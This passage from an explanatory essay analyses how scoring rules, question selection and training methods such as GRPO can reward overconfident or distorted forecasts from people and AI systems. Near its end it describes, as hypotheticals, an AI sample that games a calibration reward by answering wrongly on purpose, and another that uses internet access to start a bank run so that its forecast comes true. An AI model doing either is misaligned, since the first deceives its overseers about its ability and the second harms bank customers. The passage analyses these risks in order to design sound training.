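The size of this bias depends on the forecaster. The average entrant's adjusted score varied by 0.035 between the most and least favourable price ranges, which is twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, it varied by 0.013. The superforecasters' own mix of questions changed their expected adjusted score by only 0.0006. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for unadjusted Brier scores.

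Adjustment can't fully replace a contest on the same questions. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024. The comparison therefore relies on other models that link the two sets of questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raises the same objection. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment, which published the piece, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the ranking.

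Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported a "Brier Index", which is 100 times one minus the square root of the average adjusted score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. After a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the index isn't strictly proper, because taking a square root doesn't preserve properness. On a single unadjusted question, the index is the linear score from the first section, which rewards claiming certainty. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks with more questions. If a forecaster believes that each of ten independent events is 70% likely, she maximizes her expected index by stating about 72% for each. With 500 such events, she should exaggerate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The institute notes that switching to the index doesn't affect the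 ranking, because the forecaster with the lower average score always has the higher index.

### Scores weighted by time

Many sites let forecasters join a question at any time and update until it resolves, so the sites must decide how much each day counts toward the score. Good Judgment Open, a public site, multiplied a forecaster's average Brier score on a question by the share of the question's open period when she had a forecast in place. The site could then subtract the crowd's score, which doesn't affect the argument below.

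The flaw Sempere and Lawsen identified is that the site measured each question's open period up to the day it actually resolved. If a question scheduled for 100 days resolves after 10, a forecast covering those 10 days gets full weight. If the question runs for all 100 days, the same forecast gets a tenth of the weight. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolve early only if it happens, so early forecasts count for more when the answer is "yes".

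Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after exactly two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for a year. Ann's forecast for the first two weeks has a weight of 1 if the answer is "yes" and 2/52 if it is "no", so her best report is 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen also give a less extreme example. On each of four days, an event that hasn't happened yet has a 25% chance of happening at noon. The table compares the expected Brier scores of forecasts a person could make each morning, where lower is better. The last row uses the forecasts that minimize the site's score.

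| Forecasts on the four mornings | Score weighted as on the site | Proper version |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 68%, 58%, 44%, 25% | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Extremized: 80%, 65%, 35%, 20% | 0.182 | 0.160 |
| Best under the site's rule: 84%, 68%, 48%, 25% | 0.178 | 0.163 |

(Sempere and Lawsen list the first extremized forecast as 75%, but their scores match 80%.)

They conclude that the site's rule can reward extremizing. More precisely, it rewards overstating the chance of "yes". In this example, overstating "yes" is also extremizing on the first two mornings, when the honest forecast is above 50%. On the third morning, the honest forecast is 44%. Extremizing lowers it to 35%, while the best report under the site's rule is 48%.

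The proper version divides by the question's scheduled length instead of its actual length, so each day has the same weight whether the answer turns out to be "yes" or "no". But questions that resolve early are then worth fewer points, which Sempere and Lawsen say often surprised new users of Metaculus. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which count only the forecast in place at one chosen moment, usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast. These avoid weighting by time, but they don't reward later updates.

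Sempere and Lawsen were unsure how much the flaw had mattered, but they guessed that it had mattered little. Good Judgment had won a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and claimed that its superforecasters had been 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. In two of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, exploiting the rule improved a forecaster's relative position by only about 10% to 20%, so they thought Good Judgment would have won anyway. They worried more about the formulas that research teams used to combine forecasts. A team that searches for the formula with the best score may find one that exploits the flaw, so some of the evidence that extremizing improves a crowd's forecast might not hold under a proper rule.

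Good Judgment said that it had known about the problem and pointed it out during the tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. It also said that its superforecasters' platform uses a proper scoring rule.

There is weak evidence, from one question, that the flaw affected ordinary users. The crowd's early forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 were too high, as the rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone consciously inflated their forecasts. Forecasters learn from their scores, and those who happen to overstate the chance of "yes" rise in the ranking. But people may also overestimate the chance of dramatic events for other reasons.

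### When the outcome affects which questions count

The distortion in the Good Judgment Open example has a general formula. Suppose a sponsor scores a question with probability s₁ if the answer turns out to be "yes" and s₀ if it turns out to be "no". If Ann believes p and states r, her expected Brier penalty is

p s₁(1 − r)² + (1 − p)s₀ r².

This is smallest when

r = p s₁ / (p s₁ + (1 − p)s₀).

Her best stated odds are therefore her believed odds multiplied by s₁/s₀. If she believes 30% and the sponsor scores every "yes" but only half of the "no" answers, she should state 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or 46%. The result also holds for the log score, and when s₁ and s₀ are weights rather than probabilities, as in the two-week example, where they were 1 and 2/52.

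| Ann's belief | Best report if half of the "no" answers count | Best report if a tenth of them count |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 70% | 82% | 96% |

The best report is the probability of "yes" given that the sponsor scores the question. Of 100 questions with a 30% chance of "yes", about 30 resolve "yes" and 70 resolve "no". The sponsor scores all of the first group and about 35 of the second, so about 46% of the scored questions resolve "yes". In a calibration check on the scored questions, Ann's honest forecasts of 30% will look too low, while a forecaster who states 46% will look well calibrated.

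Selection that doesn't depend on the outcome causes no such problem. If the sponsor discards half of all questions at random, s₁ equals s₀ and honest reporting remains optimal.

The same formula shows a fault in a common way of adjusting for difficulty. To correct for forecasters' choice of easy questions, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the mean Brier score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is harmless in a large field, but the standard deviation depends on the outcome. If rivals state 5%, 10% and 15%, their Brier scores have a standard deviation of about 0.008 if the event doesn't happen and 0.073 if it does. Ann's errors therefore count about nine times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens. If she believes 10%, her best report is about 1%.

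*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* standardized scores in the same way, for each question and day. In both works, researchers did this to compare forecasters or groups. Forecasters who didn't know about the adjustment had no reason to respond to it, but it could still rank an overconfident forecaster above an honest one.

### Questions that can resolve early

A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can resolve "yes" next week, but it usually can't resolve "no" for years. If a contest ends after one year and scores only resolved questions, such a question counts only if the event happens within that year. With s₀ equal to zero, Ann's best report is then 100%, however unlikely she thinks the event is. The CSET-Foretell forecaster quoted earlier expected to lose interest in his score before a "no" could resolve, which gave him nearly the same incentive, and he knowingly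 exploited it. A contest organiser can create this incentive accidentally just by choosing a closing date.

Researchers face this problem when they test AI systems on past questions to avoid waiting for new events. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset by Halawi and co-authors of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in this way. In a dataset by Tao and co-authors, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

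The selection of questions can also favour "no". Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 test that includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer by 2025 only if she had died. A system that knows the test date can work out that the answer is "no" without forecasting.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the researchers could have confirmed every possible answer by the date of the test. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives an example. The question, dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The official release of August 13 will confirm either a yes or a no, so the question is kept whatever the outcome. This rule leaves fewer questions to test on.

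### Questions written from the news

Some researchers generate test questions from news articles published after the event. Journalists report what happened more often than what failed to happen, so these questions tend to resolve "yes".

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of getting an article and then a question if it happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If Ann believes an event is 10% likely, her best report on a question about it is 53%. An AI system can learn to make this adjustment from past questions without knowing how the researchers wrote them.

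Paleka and colleagues found that such questions often give away their answers. Even weak classifiers, simple programs that sort items into categories, were right more than 80% of the time on yes/no questions that Dai and co-authors had generated from news. Many questions were also too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimated that over 90% of the questions in the dataset were like this, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

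News can also leave out other "no" answers, because journalists write less about a company after it shuts down. Researchers are then less likely to generate questions about its later revenue, although a forecaster working before the shutdown could reasonably have faced them. The test questions are therefore mostly about companies that survived.

Dai and co-authors, like Paleka and co-authors before them, added slightly altered questions with the opposite answer. This is only a partial fix. If half the questions in a set resolve "yes", a forecaster does well to start from 50%, even if such events happen 10% of the time in the real world. If she has evidence that would justify raising a 10% estimate to 20%, her best report in the balanced set is 69%. The altered questions are often as oddly specific as the originals.

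### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The public tends to judge forecasters after something has gone wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, with a reduced sentence. Forecasters who expect people to check their forecasts only after disasters do best to predict disaster every time.

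Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. Each outcome is a random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster has partial information about each outcome and uses it correctly. A second forecaster has no such information and always reports the overall bell curve. An "extremist" has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every estimate. The table gives their average errors, first over all outcomes and then over only the highest 5%. Lower is better in every column.

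| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% | Log loss, all outcomes | Log loss, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| No clue | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal happens only when outcomes are fairly hard to predict. When the clue is very informative, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the highest outcomes.

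Gneiting and Ranjan are credited with proving in 2011 that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The forecaster's best report is then their believed probability of each outcome multiplied by that outcome's weight, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The formula for yes/no questions is a special case of this.

A sponsor who cares most about extremes can keep honesty optimal by asking about extremes and scoring every forecast, instead of scoring only the extreme outcomes. For example, he can ask every year whether a river will rise above five metres, and score the forecast whether or not it does. The threshold-weighted score that Lerch and colleagues describe adds up Brier scores for many such thresholds. In the simulation, a version using only thresholds in the highest 5% gives the perfect forecaster 0.018, the uninformed forecaster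 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. This restores the correct order, but the two best forecasters are hard to tell apart. In another simulation, where very few outcomes were extreme, the ordinary log score over all outcomes was better than the weighted scores at identifying the correct forecast.

Researchers can safely sort questions by the forecasts instead of the outcomes. For example, they could check how often floods followed forecasts above 20%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* sorts questions this way, dividing them by difficulty using the AI systems' average forecasts, not the answers. But a sponsor who paid Ann only for forecasts above 20% would let her choose which questions she was paid for, as the geologist could when the oil company was able to test forecasts only where it drilled.

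### Wording and rulings

Forecasters can also gain from how a question is worded. Suppose a question's title asks whether a strike will end by June 1, but its rules require a signed contract. Most forecasters read only the title and state 90%. Ann reads the rules and believes there is a 20% chance that a contract will be signed by then. Her expected Brier score is 0.16 and theirs is 0.65.

Ann's report is honest. If the mismatch was an accident, she deserves credit for reading carefully, but if she wrote the question herself, she may have set a trap. Either way, the sponsor learns little about the strike. Astral Codex Ten complained in passing that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria", but gave no examples, so the remark doesn't show how common deliberate traps are.

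A forecaster may also be able to influence the ruling. Suppose Ann thinks a question has a 60% chance of a clear "yes", a 30% chance of a clear "no" and a 10% chance of an ambiguous result that the sponsor could decide either way. If he decides ambiguous results by a coin toss, her honest forecast is 65%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2275. If she can always persuade him, she does best to argue for "yes" and state 70%, which improves her expected score to 0.21. Arguing for "no" and stating 60% would give her 0.24. She therefore has a reason to push unclear cases towards the outcome she thinks more likely.

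A sponsor can reduce this influence by naming the answer's source in advance, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* does, and by having someone who doesn't forecast decide unclear cases without seeing the forecasts. People can still tamper with a named source, as someone is suspected of doing at the Paris weather station.

Cancelling disputed questions can bring back selection by outcome. Suppose the sponsor cancels a fifth of the questions that would have resolved "yes", because people argue over whether the event happened, and none that would have resolved "no". A forecaster who believes 50% should state 44%.

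### When the official answer is wrong

Even without any manipulation, the person who resolves a question may make a mistake. If mistakes happen at a rate e in either direction, an event with probability p has a chance of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

of officially resolving "yes". With a 3% error rate, a forecaster who believes an event is 99% likely should state about 96%, and one who believes it is 1% likely should state about 4%. A belief of 50% needs no adjustment.

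The adjustment matters much more under the log score. If the forecaster ignores errors and states 99%, she worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0009 but her expected log score by 0.025, or about 15%.

If errors go only one way, the best report shifts only in that direction. Suppose the sponsor relies on news coverage that misses one riot in ten but never includes a riot that didn't happen. The best report is then 90% of the probability the forecaster assigns to a riot.

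A forecaster who makes these adjustments is honestly predicting the official answer, but a sponsor usually wants to know about the event itself. If the sponsor knows the error rate and knows that she has allowed for it, he can recover her belief about the event. With an error rate of 3%, he subtracts 0.03 from her report and divides by 0.94, which turns 96.06% back into 99%. If she ignored the errors and reported 99%, the same correction gives an impossible 102%.

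## AI systems trained on forecast scores

Developers can train a language model to forecast by rewarding it with a proper score. As with the fitting methods in the first section, this doesn't require the model to aim for the reward. Its forecasts will tend towards honesty only if the whole training procedure, of which the scoring rule is one part, favours honest forecasts.

### From a score to an update

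Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, describe a typical training loop. One of their questions asks whether the Trump administration will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports, or a suspension of them, before March 1, 2026. The loop has five steps:

1. The model receives the question and news published up to a cutoff date, here January 15, 2026.
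2. It reasons in writing and states a probability, eight separate times. The software picks words partly at random, so the eight forecasts differ.
3. A separate program, which sees later news but not the forecasts, decides whether the event happened.
4. A scoring rule turns each forecast into a reward.
5. The training software adjusts the model so that texts with better rewards than the group's average become more likely, and the rest less likely.

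Turtel and colleagues repeated this 200 times with 32 questions each time, which makes 51,200 forecasts.

The model learns only through the fifth step, the update. How strongly the update reinforces a text depends on the text's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average reward. Subtracting the average is harmless for nearly the same reason that peer scores are. The difference is that the group's average includes the forecast being scored, but with eight forecasts this only shrinks every expected advantage to seven eighths of what it would be if the average left that forecast out.

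Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that groups with widely and narrowly spread rewards produce updates of similar size. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes forecasts overconfident.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model samples four forecasts. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

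| Sampled forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Expected advantage | Expected advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

The update would reinforce the honest forecast of 70% most if the rewards weren't divided by their standard deviation, but the division makes it reinforce 90% most and slightly discourage 70%. The four rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so the division enlarges the small gains for a confident hit about three times as much as the large penalties for a confident miss.

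### How far the target moves

Let σ₁ be the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the same figure if it doesn't. Bereket and Leskovec show that, in a large group, GRPO in effect multiplies the first outcome's contribution to the expected advantage by 1/σ₁ and the second's by 1/σ₀. (GRPO also adds a small constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Weights that vary with the outcome are the problem from the previous section, and the same formula applies. The update favours reports whose odds are

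p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁.

What follows is a worked approximation from their formula, not a result that they state. Suppose the sampled forecasts cluster around some value r, with a small standard deviation s. Near r, raising the forecast improves the Brier score at a rate of 2(1 − r) if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of 2r if it doesn't. So σ₁ is about 2(1 − r)s, σ₀ is about 2rs, and the target odds are about

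p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).

The log score and every other smooth, strictly proper rule give the same result, because honest reporting can be optimal at r only if the two rates are in the ratio 1 − r to r.

If the event has a 70% chance and the model already forecasts 70%, its target odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target moves to 93%, then to 97%, and so on up to the highest forecast the developers allow. For an event with a 30% chance, the forecasts move towards zero in the same way. If the chance is exactly 50%, the target equals the current forecast, so nothing pulls the forecasts back to 50% if they drift.

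In a tight group, a forecast one standard deviation above the average gets an advantage of about +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't. The division has turned a proper rule into the linear score from the first section, which is improper because it rewards claiming certainty.

With only two samples, the result is exact. Each reward differs from the average by half the gap between the two rewards, which is also the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The two forecasts are therefore in a winner-take-all contest, like Ann and Ben on a single question, and the choice of strictly proper rule doesn't affect which one wins.

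The distortion depends on how the forecasts are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division causes no distortion. Bereket and Leskovec simulated an event with a 70% chance. GRPO's advantages were close to correct when the forecasts were evenly spread, too favourable to overconfident forecasts when they clustered around 70%, and more so once they had moved higher. Training can therefore begin with nearly correct advantages and start to favour overconfidence as the model's forecasts approach the true probability.

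### Evidence from three kinds of question

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on made-up data, where they knew the true probabilities. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes" drawn at random between 0 and 1. Their model was a minimal program that picked one of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%, for each category and was rewarded with the log score.

Under GRPO, forecasts ended at 99% for every category with a chance above one half and at 1% for every category with a chance below it. Removing GRPO's division by the spread of rewards fixed this, as did switching to the training methods RLOO or PPO, which omit it.

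They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on results from real biology experiments. For each question, the model estimated how likely it was that suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten bins of forecasts. Accuracy is how often the outcome the model rated more likely was correct.

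| Training method | Calibration error, made-up data | Accuracy, made-up data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

The 0.239 figure is about what the theory predicts. If the categories' true chances are spread evenly, those above one half average 75%, so forecasts of 99% for all of them are 24 points too high on average. A developer who checked only accuracy would rate the four methods equally good, because moving a forecast from 70% to 99% doesn't change which outcome it marks as more likely.

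The gene experiment is the more realistic of the two, but its figure for GRPO is probably higher than a careful developer would get. Bereket and Leskovec compared all the models at the point in training where the other three methods did best. GRPO's scores on separate validation questions had begun to fall much earlier, so a developer who noticed this would have stopped sooner. They also balanced the questions so that half the answers were "yes". Strong effects are rare in practice, so even the well-calibrated models would be miscalibrated on an ordinary set of genes.

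In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the division on news events by training GLM-4.5-Air, a larger language model, on 1,028 events from Polymarket. The model searched for news itself and forecast most events on several dates. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each time with and without the division. In both cases, dividing made the forecasts too extreme. The Brier and log scores on later events got worse, while the share of events on which the outcome the model rated most likely happened didn't change significantly.

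Ye and colleagues also extend the theory to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where the division doesn't always produce overconfidence. Suppose candidates A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the sampled forecasts are close to these figures, differing almost entirely in how they split the combined 80% between A and B. The rewards then vary least if C wins, so the division gives a win for C the most weight. By their formula, this raises the target for C from 20% to roughly 50%.

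### Five proper rules, five forecasters

Turtel and colleagues avoid the division and mainly ask whether it matters which proper rule supplies the reward. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events and tested it on another 965. They used the Brier and log scores and three other strictly proper rules. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by √(r² + (1 − r)²). Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) puts more on those near 50%.

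These results are based on five forecasts per test question. The last column is the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
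| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

Training with each of the five rewards improved the model's Brier score by more than chance would explain. For comparison, always forecasting 27%, the share of "yes" answers in the training questions, would have scored 0.204.

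The weak result for Beta(8,8) shows how a strictly proper rule can still provide a poor training signal. The expected score lost to a small misreport is about 1,300 times smaller near 10% than near 50%. An honest report still has the best expected score at 10%, but its advantage is so small that training does little to correct misreports there, and most of these events were unlikely.

The ranking of the other four is much less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained each model in the main comparison only once, and training involves chance. When they trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the average Brier score was 0.1651 with the log reward and 0.1662 with the Brier reward. This reverses their order in the table. Scores from repeated runs with the same reward differed by up to 0.0047, more than the difference between the first and fourth best models. The log reward still had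 the lower average calibration error, at 0.043 against 0.066.

The first three authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software built the question set, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of training. The company has no obvious stake in which rule does best, so this interest is a better reason to want an independent test of the improvement over the original model than to doubt the comparison between rewards.

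Turtel and colleagues leave out GRPO's division because it makes the size of the learning signal depend on which forecasts the model happened to sample. They also leave out a common penalty for drifting from the original model, because it would trade forecast quality against similarity to that model.

As a simplified case, suppose the original model's forecasts scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the true chance is 70%, and the reward is the Brier score minus the penalty. The best average forecast is then 63% if the penalty has a weight of 0.01, and 69% if the weight is 0.001. The penalty breaks the first condition for honest reports because it depends on the report, but a small penalty may do little harm. Bereket and Leskovec kept a small one in the gene experiment, and their models without the division were still well calibrated.

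Limits on the log score need similar care. Turtel and colleagues move every forecast into the range from 0.1% to 99.9% before scoring it, so a model whose actual estimate is 0.05% gets the same expected score from any report up to 0.1%. Ye and colleagues examine a version that limits only the probability given to the actual outcome, counting it as at least 0.1%. There, a model whose actual estimate is 0.05% gets its best expected score by reporting zero.

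### Confidence in one's own answers

Developers also use proper scores to train models to state how confident they are in their own answers, for example to mathematics problems. Because the model chooses its answer, it also chooses the event it forecasts. Like the manager who could delay her own project, it can make the outcome easier to predict by giving a wrong answer.

Suppose a model's only reward is the negative Brier score of its stated confidence. If it gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right and honestly reports 60% confidence, it gets −0.24 on average. It can get 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an absurd answer and reporting zero confidence.

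Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p², so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The extra point works like the bonus for finishing on time, which removed the manager's incentive for sabotage.

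The same addition doesn't rescue the log score. The table gives the expected reward when the model states its confidence honestly.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier term only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log term and one point for a correct answer, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt unless the attempt has at least about a 65% chance of being right. Raising the reward for a correct answer to five points lowers that threshold to about 2%, but no finite reward eliminates it, because as the chance of being right approaches zero, the expected log penalty shrinks more slowly than the expected reward for a correct answer.

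Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score. The reward for a correct answer must also be large enough that the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. One point is just enough with the Brier term, but with half a point, a deliberately wrong answer would score better on average than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of being right. A developer who prefers the log score could restrict confidence to between 1% and 99% and make a correct answer worth at least 4.6 points.

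These results show which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training may not find that behaviour. Damani and colleagues predict that larger models trained only for calibration may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. Their experiments show that the combined reward works in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, and they had removed some of those paragraphs.

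| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy, which is evidence against deliberate failure. Calibration only partly transferred to other tasks. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

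### Whether a forecast can reach its outcome

Turtel and colleagues trained their model on the tariff question after the answer was settled. No forecast could change the answer, so the training update could not reinforce steering the event. In their proofs, Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that the questions, evidence and outcomes do not depend on how the model forecasts.

Resolved questions have a different weakness because their answers may leak to the model. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of leak in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. The evidence may include something published after the cutoff, or the model may have read about the outcome in its original training data. Ye and colleagues guard against the second kind by training only on forecasts dated after the public release of their model. Honesty remains as good a policy after a leak, since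 a model that has seen the answer should report near certainty. But the leak rewards the model for finding answers instead of forecasting them. Biased question sets can also distort its reports.

Training on resolved questions rules out any influence on the outcomes only if the forecasts were also made after the questions resolved. Suppose a company sells forecasts in the spring and trains its model on those forecasts and their scores in the autumn. Every question has resolved by then, but customers saw the forecasts while the events were still open, so the forecasts could have influenced the outcomes. The company can avoid this by sampling new forecasts on the old questions for training.

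Training on live questions can therefore reward influence if people act on the forecasts, or if the model can act for itself. Take the earlier example of a bank whose chance of failing is 0.3 + 0.5r when a forecaster publishes r. The expected Brier score works out at

0.3 − 0.1r,

so it improves with every increase in the forecast, all the way to 100%. A method such as PPO, which compares each reward with a separate estimate of the usual reward, would on average push the forecast upwards. PPO was well calibrated in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, but there the forecasts could not affect the outcomes.

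Comparing several forecasts of the same event gives some protection. Suppose the developers sample eight similar forecasts, publish one and score all eight against what happens to the bank. If the published forecast makes the outcome more predictable, all eight scores rise by about the same amount, and subtracting the group's average from each score removes that gain. The remaining differences in score push the forecasts towards 60%, the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. Hudson's proposal, described earlier, uses competition for a fixed total reward in the same way.

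This protection fails if one sample can state an extreme forecast and make it come true. Suppose seven samples give a 60% chance that the bank will fail, while the eighth gives 100% and uses its internet access to start a run on the bank. When the bank fails, the eighth sample has a Brier score of 0 and the others have 0.16. The eighth sample's advantage is therefore +0.14, and the update makes such behaviour more likely.

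These calculations show what an update would reinforce, but they don't show how any trained forecaster has behaved. Researchers have measured the overconfidence that GRPO's division causes, but the danger from live questions is so far theoretical. Xu and colleagues list feedback between deployed forecasts and their outcomes as a problem that still needs methods. Developers can avoid most of this feedback by keeping training forecasts private and giving the model no tools that could affect the events until those events resolve.

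## AI systems ranked on forecast scores

After training, a developer usually compares several versions of a forecasting system on the same questions and keeps the best. Companies advertise high places on public leaderboards, and customers who can't judge the forecasts themselves have little other evidence of their quality. Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, its benchmark of AI forecasters, to inform AI professionals, policymakers and journalists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup for examples of AI forecasters that "equal or beat top human performance".

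First place probably brings much more publicity and business than fifth. A leaderboard can therefore act as a winner-take-all contest even if it uses a strictly proper rule and offers no prize. The contest rules described earlier don't solve this problem. A sponsor can award its own prize by lottery, but a leaderboard's organiser doesn't control how customers and journalists reward whoever comes first.

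### Choosing the best of many versions

Ranking AI systems on forecast scores can favour overconfidence even if nobody intends to gamble. Suppose a developer tests several versions of a system on 100 independent questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving "yes". A perfect version would forecast 50% every time and have an average Brier score of 0.25. Each real version misses 50% by σ on every question, up or down at random.

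By the same arithmetic as for Aldous's simulated contestants, a version expects to score 100σ² worse than the perfect one over the whole test, and luck adds a standard deviation of 10σ. The luckiest version will be about c standard deviations above the average, where c is 1.5 for ten versions, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Its expected lead over the perfect version is therefore

10cσ − 100σ²,

which is largest when σ = c/20.

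| Versions tested | Error (σ) that gives the best top score | Top version's average Brier score on the test | Its expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 points | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| 100 | 13 points | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 | 16 points | 0.224 | 0.276 |

The true chance is always 50% in this example, so any other forecast is overconfident. As the developer tests more versions, the winner can be more overconfident, and its score overstates its accuracy by more. In practice, versions built on the same model share many of their errors, so testing 1,000 of them gives fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score.

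Developers can easily test many versions of an AI system on past questions. The Hindustan Times notes that companies can wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run it on the same questions as often as they like. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* gives one reason to distrust claims, based on past questions, that AI systems match superforecasters: information about the outcomes can leak. Choosing a version after repeated tests is another reason for distrust. A developer can correct for this selection by testing the chosen version once on new questions and publishing only that score.

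### Several entries from one developer

Entries that make different assumptions about a few major events can do much better than entries with random errors. With k independent yes-or-no uncertainties, 2ᵏ entries can cover every combination of answers, so one entry is guaranteed to get them all right.

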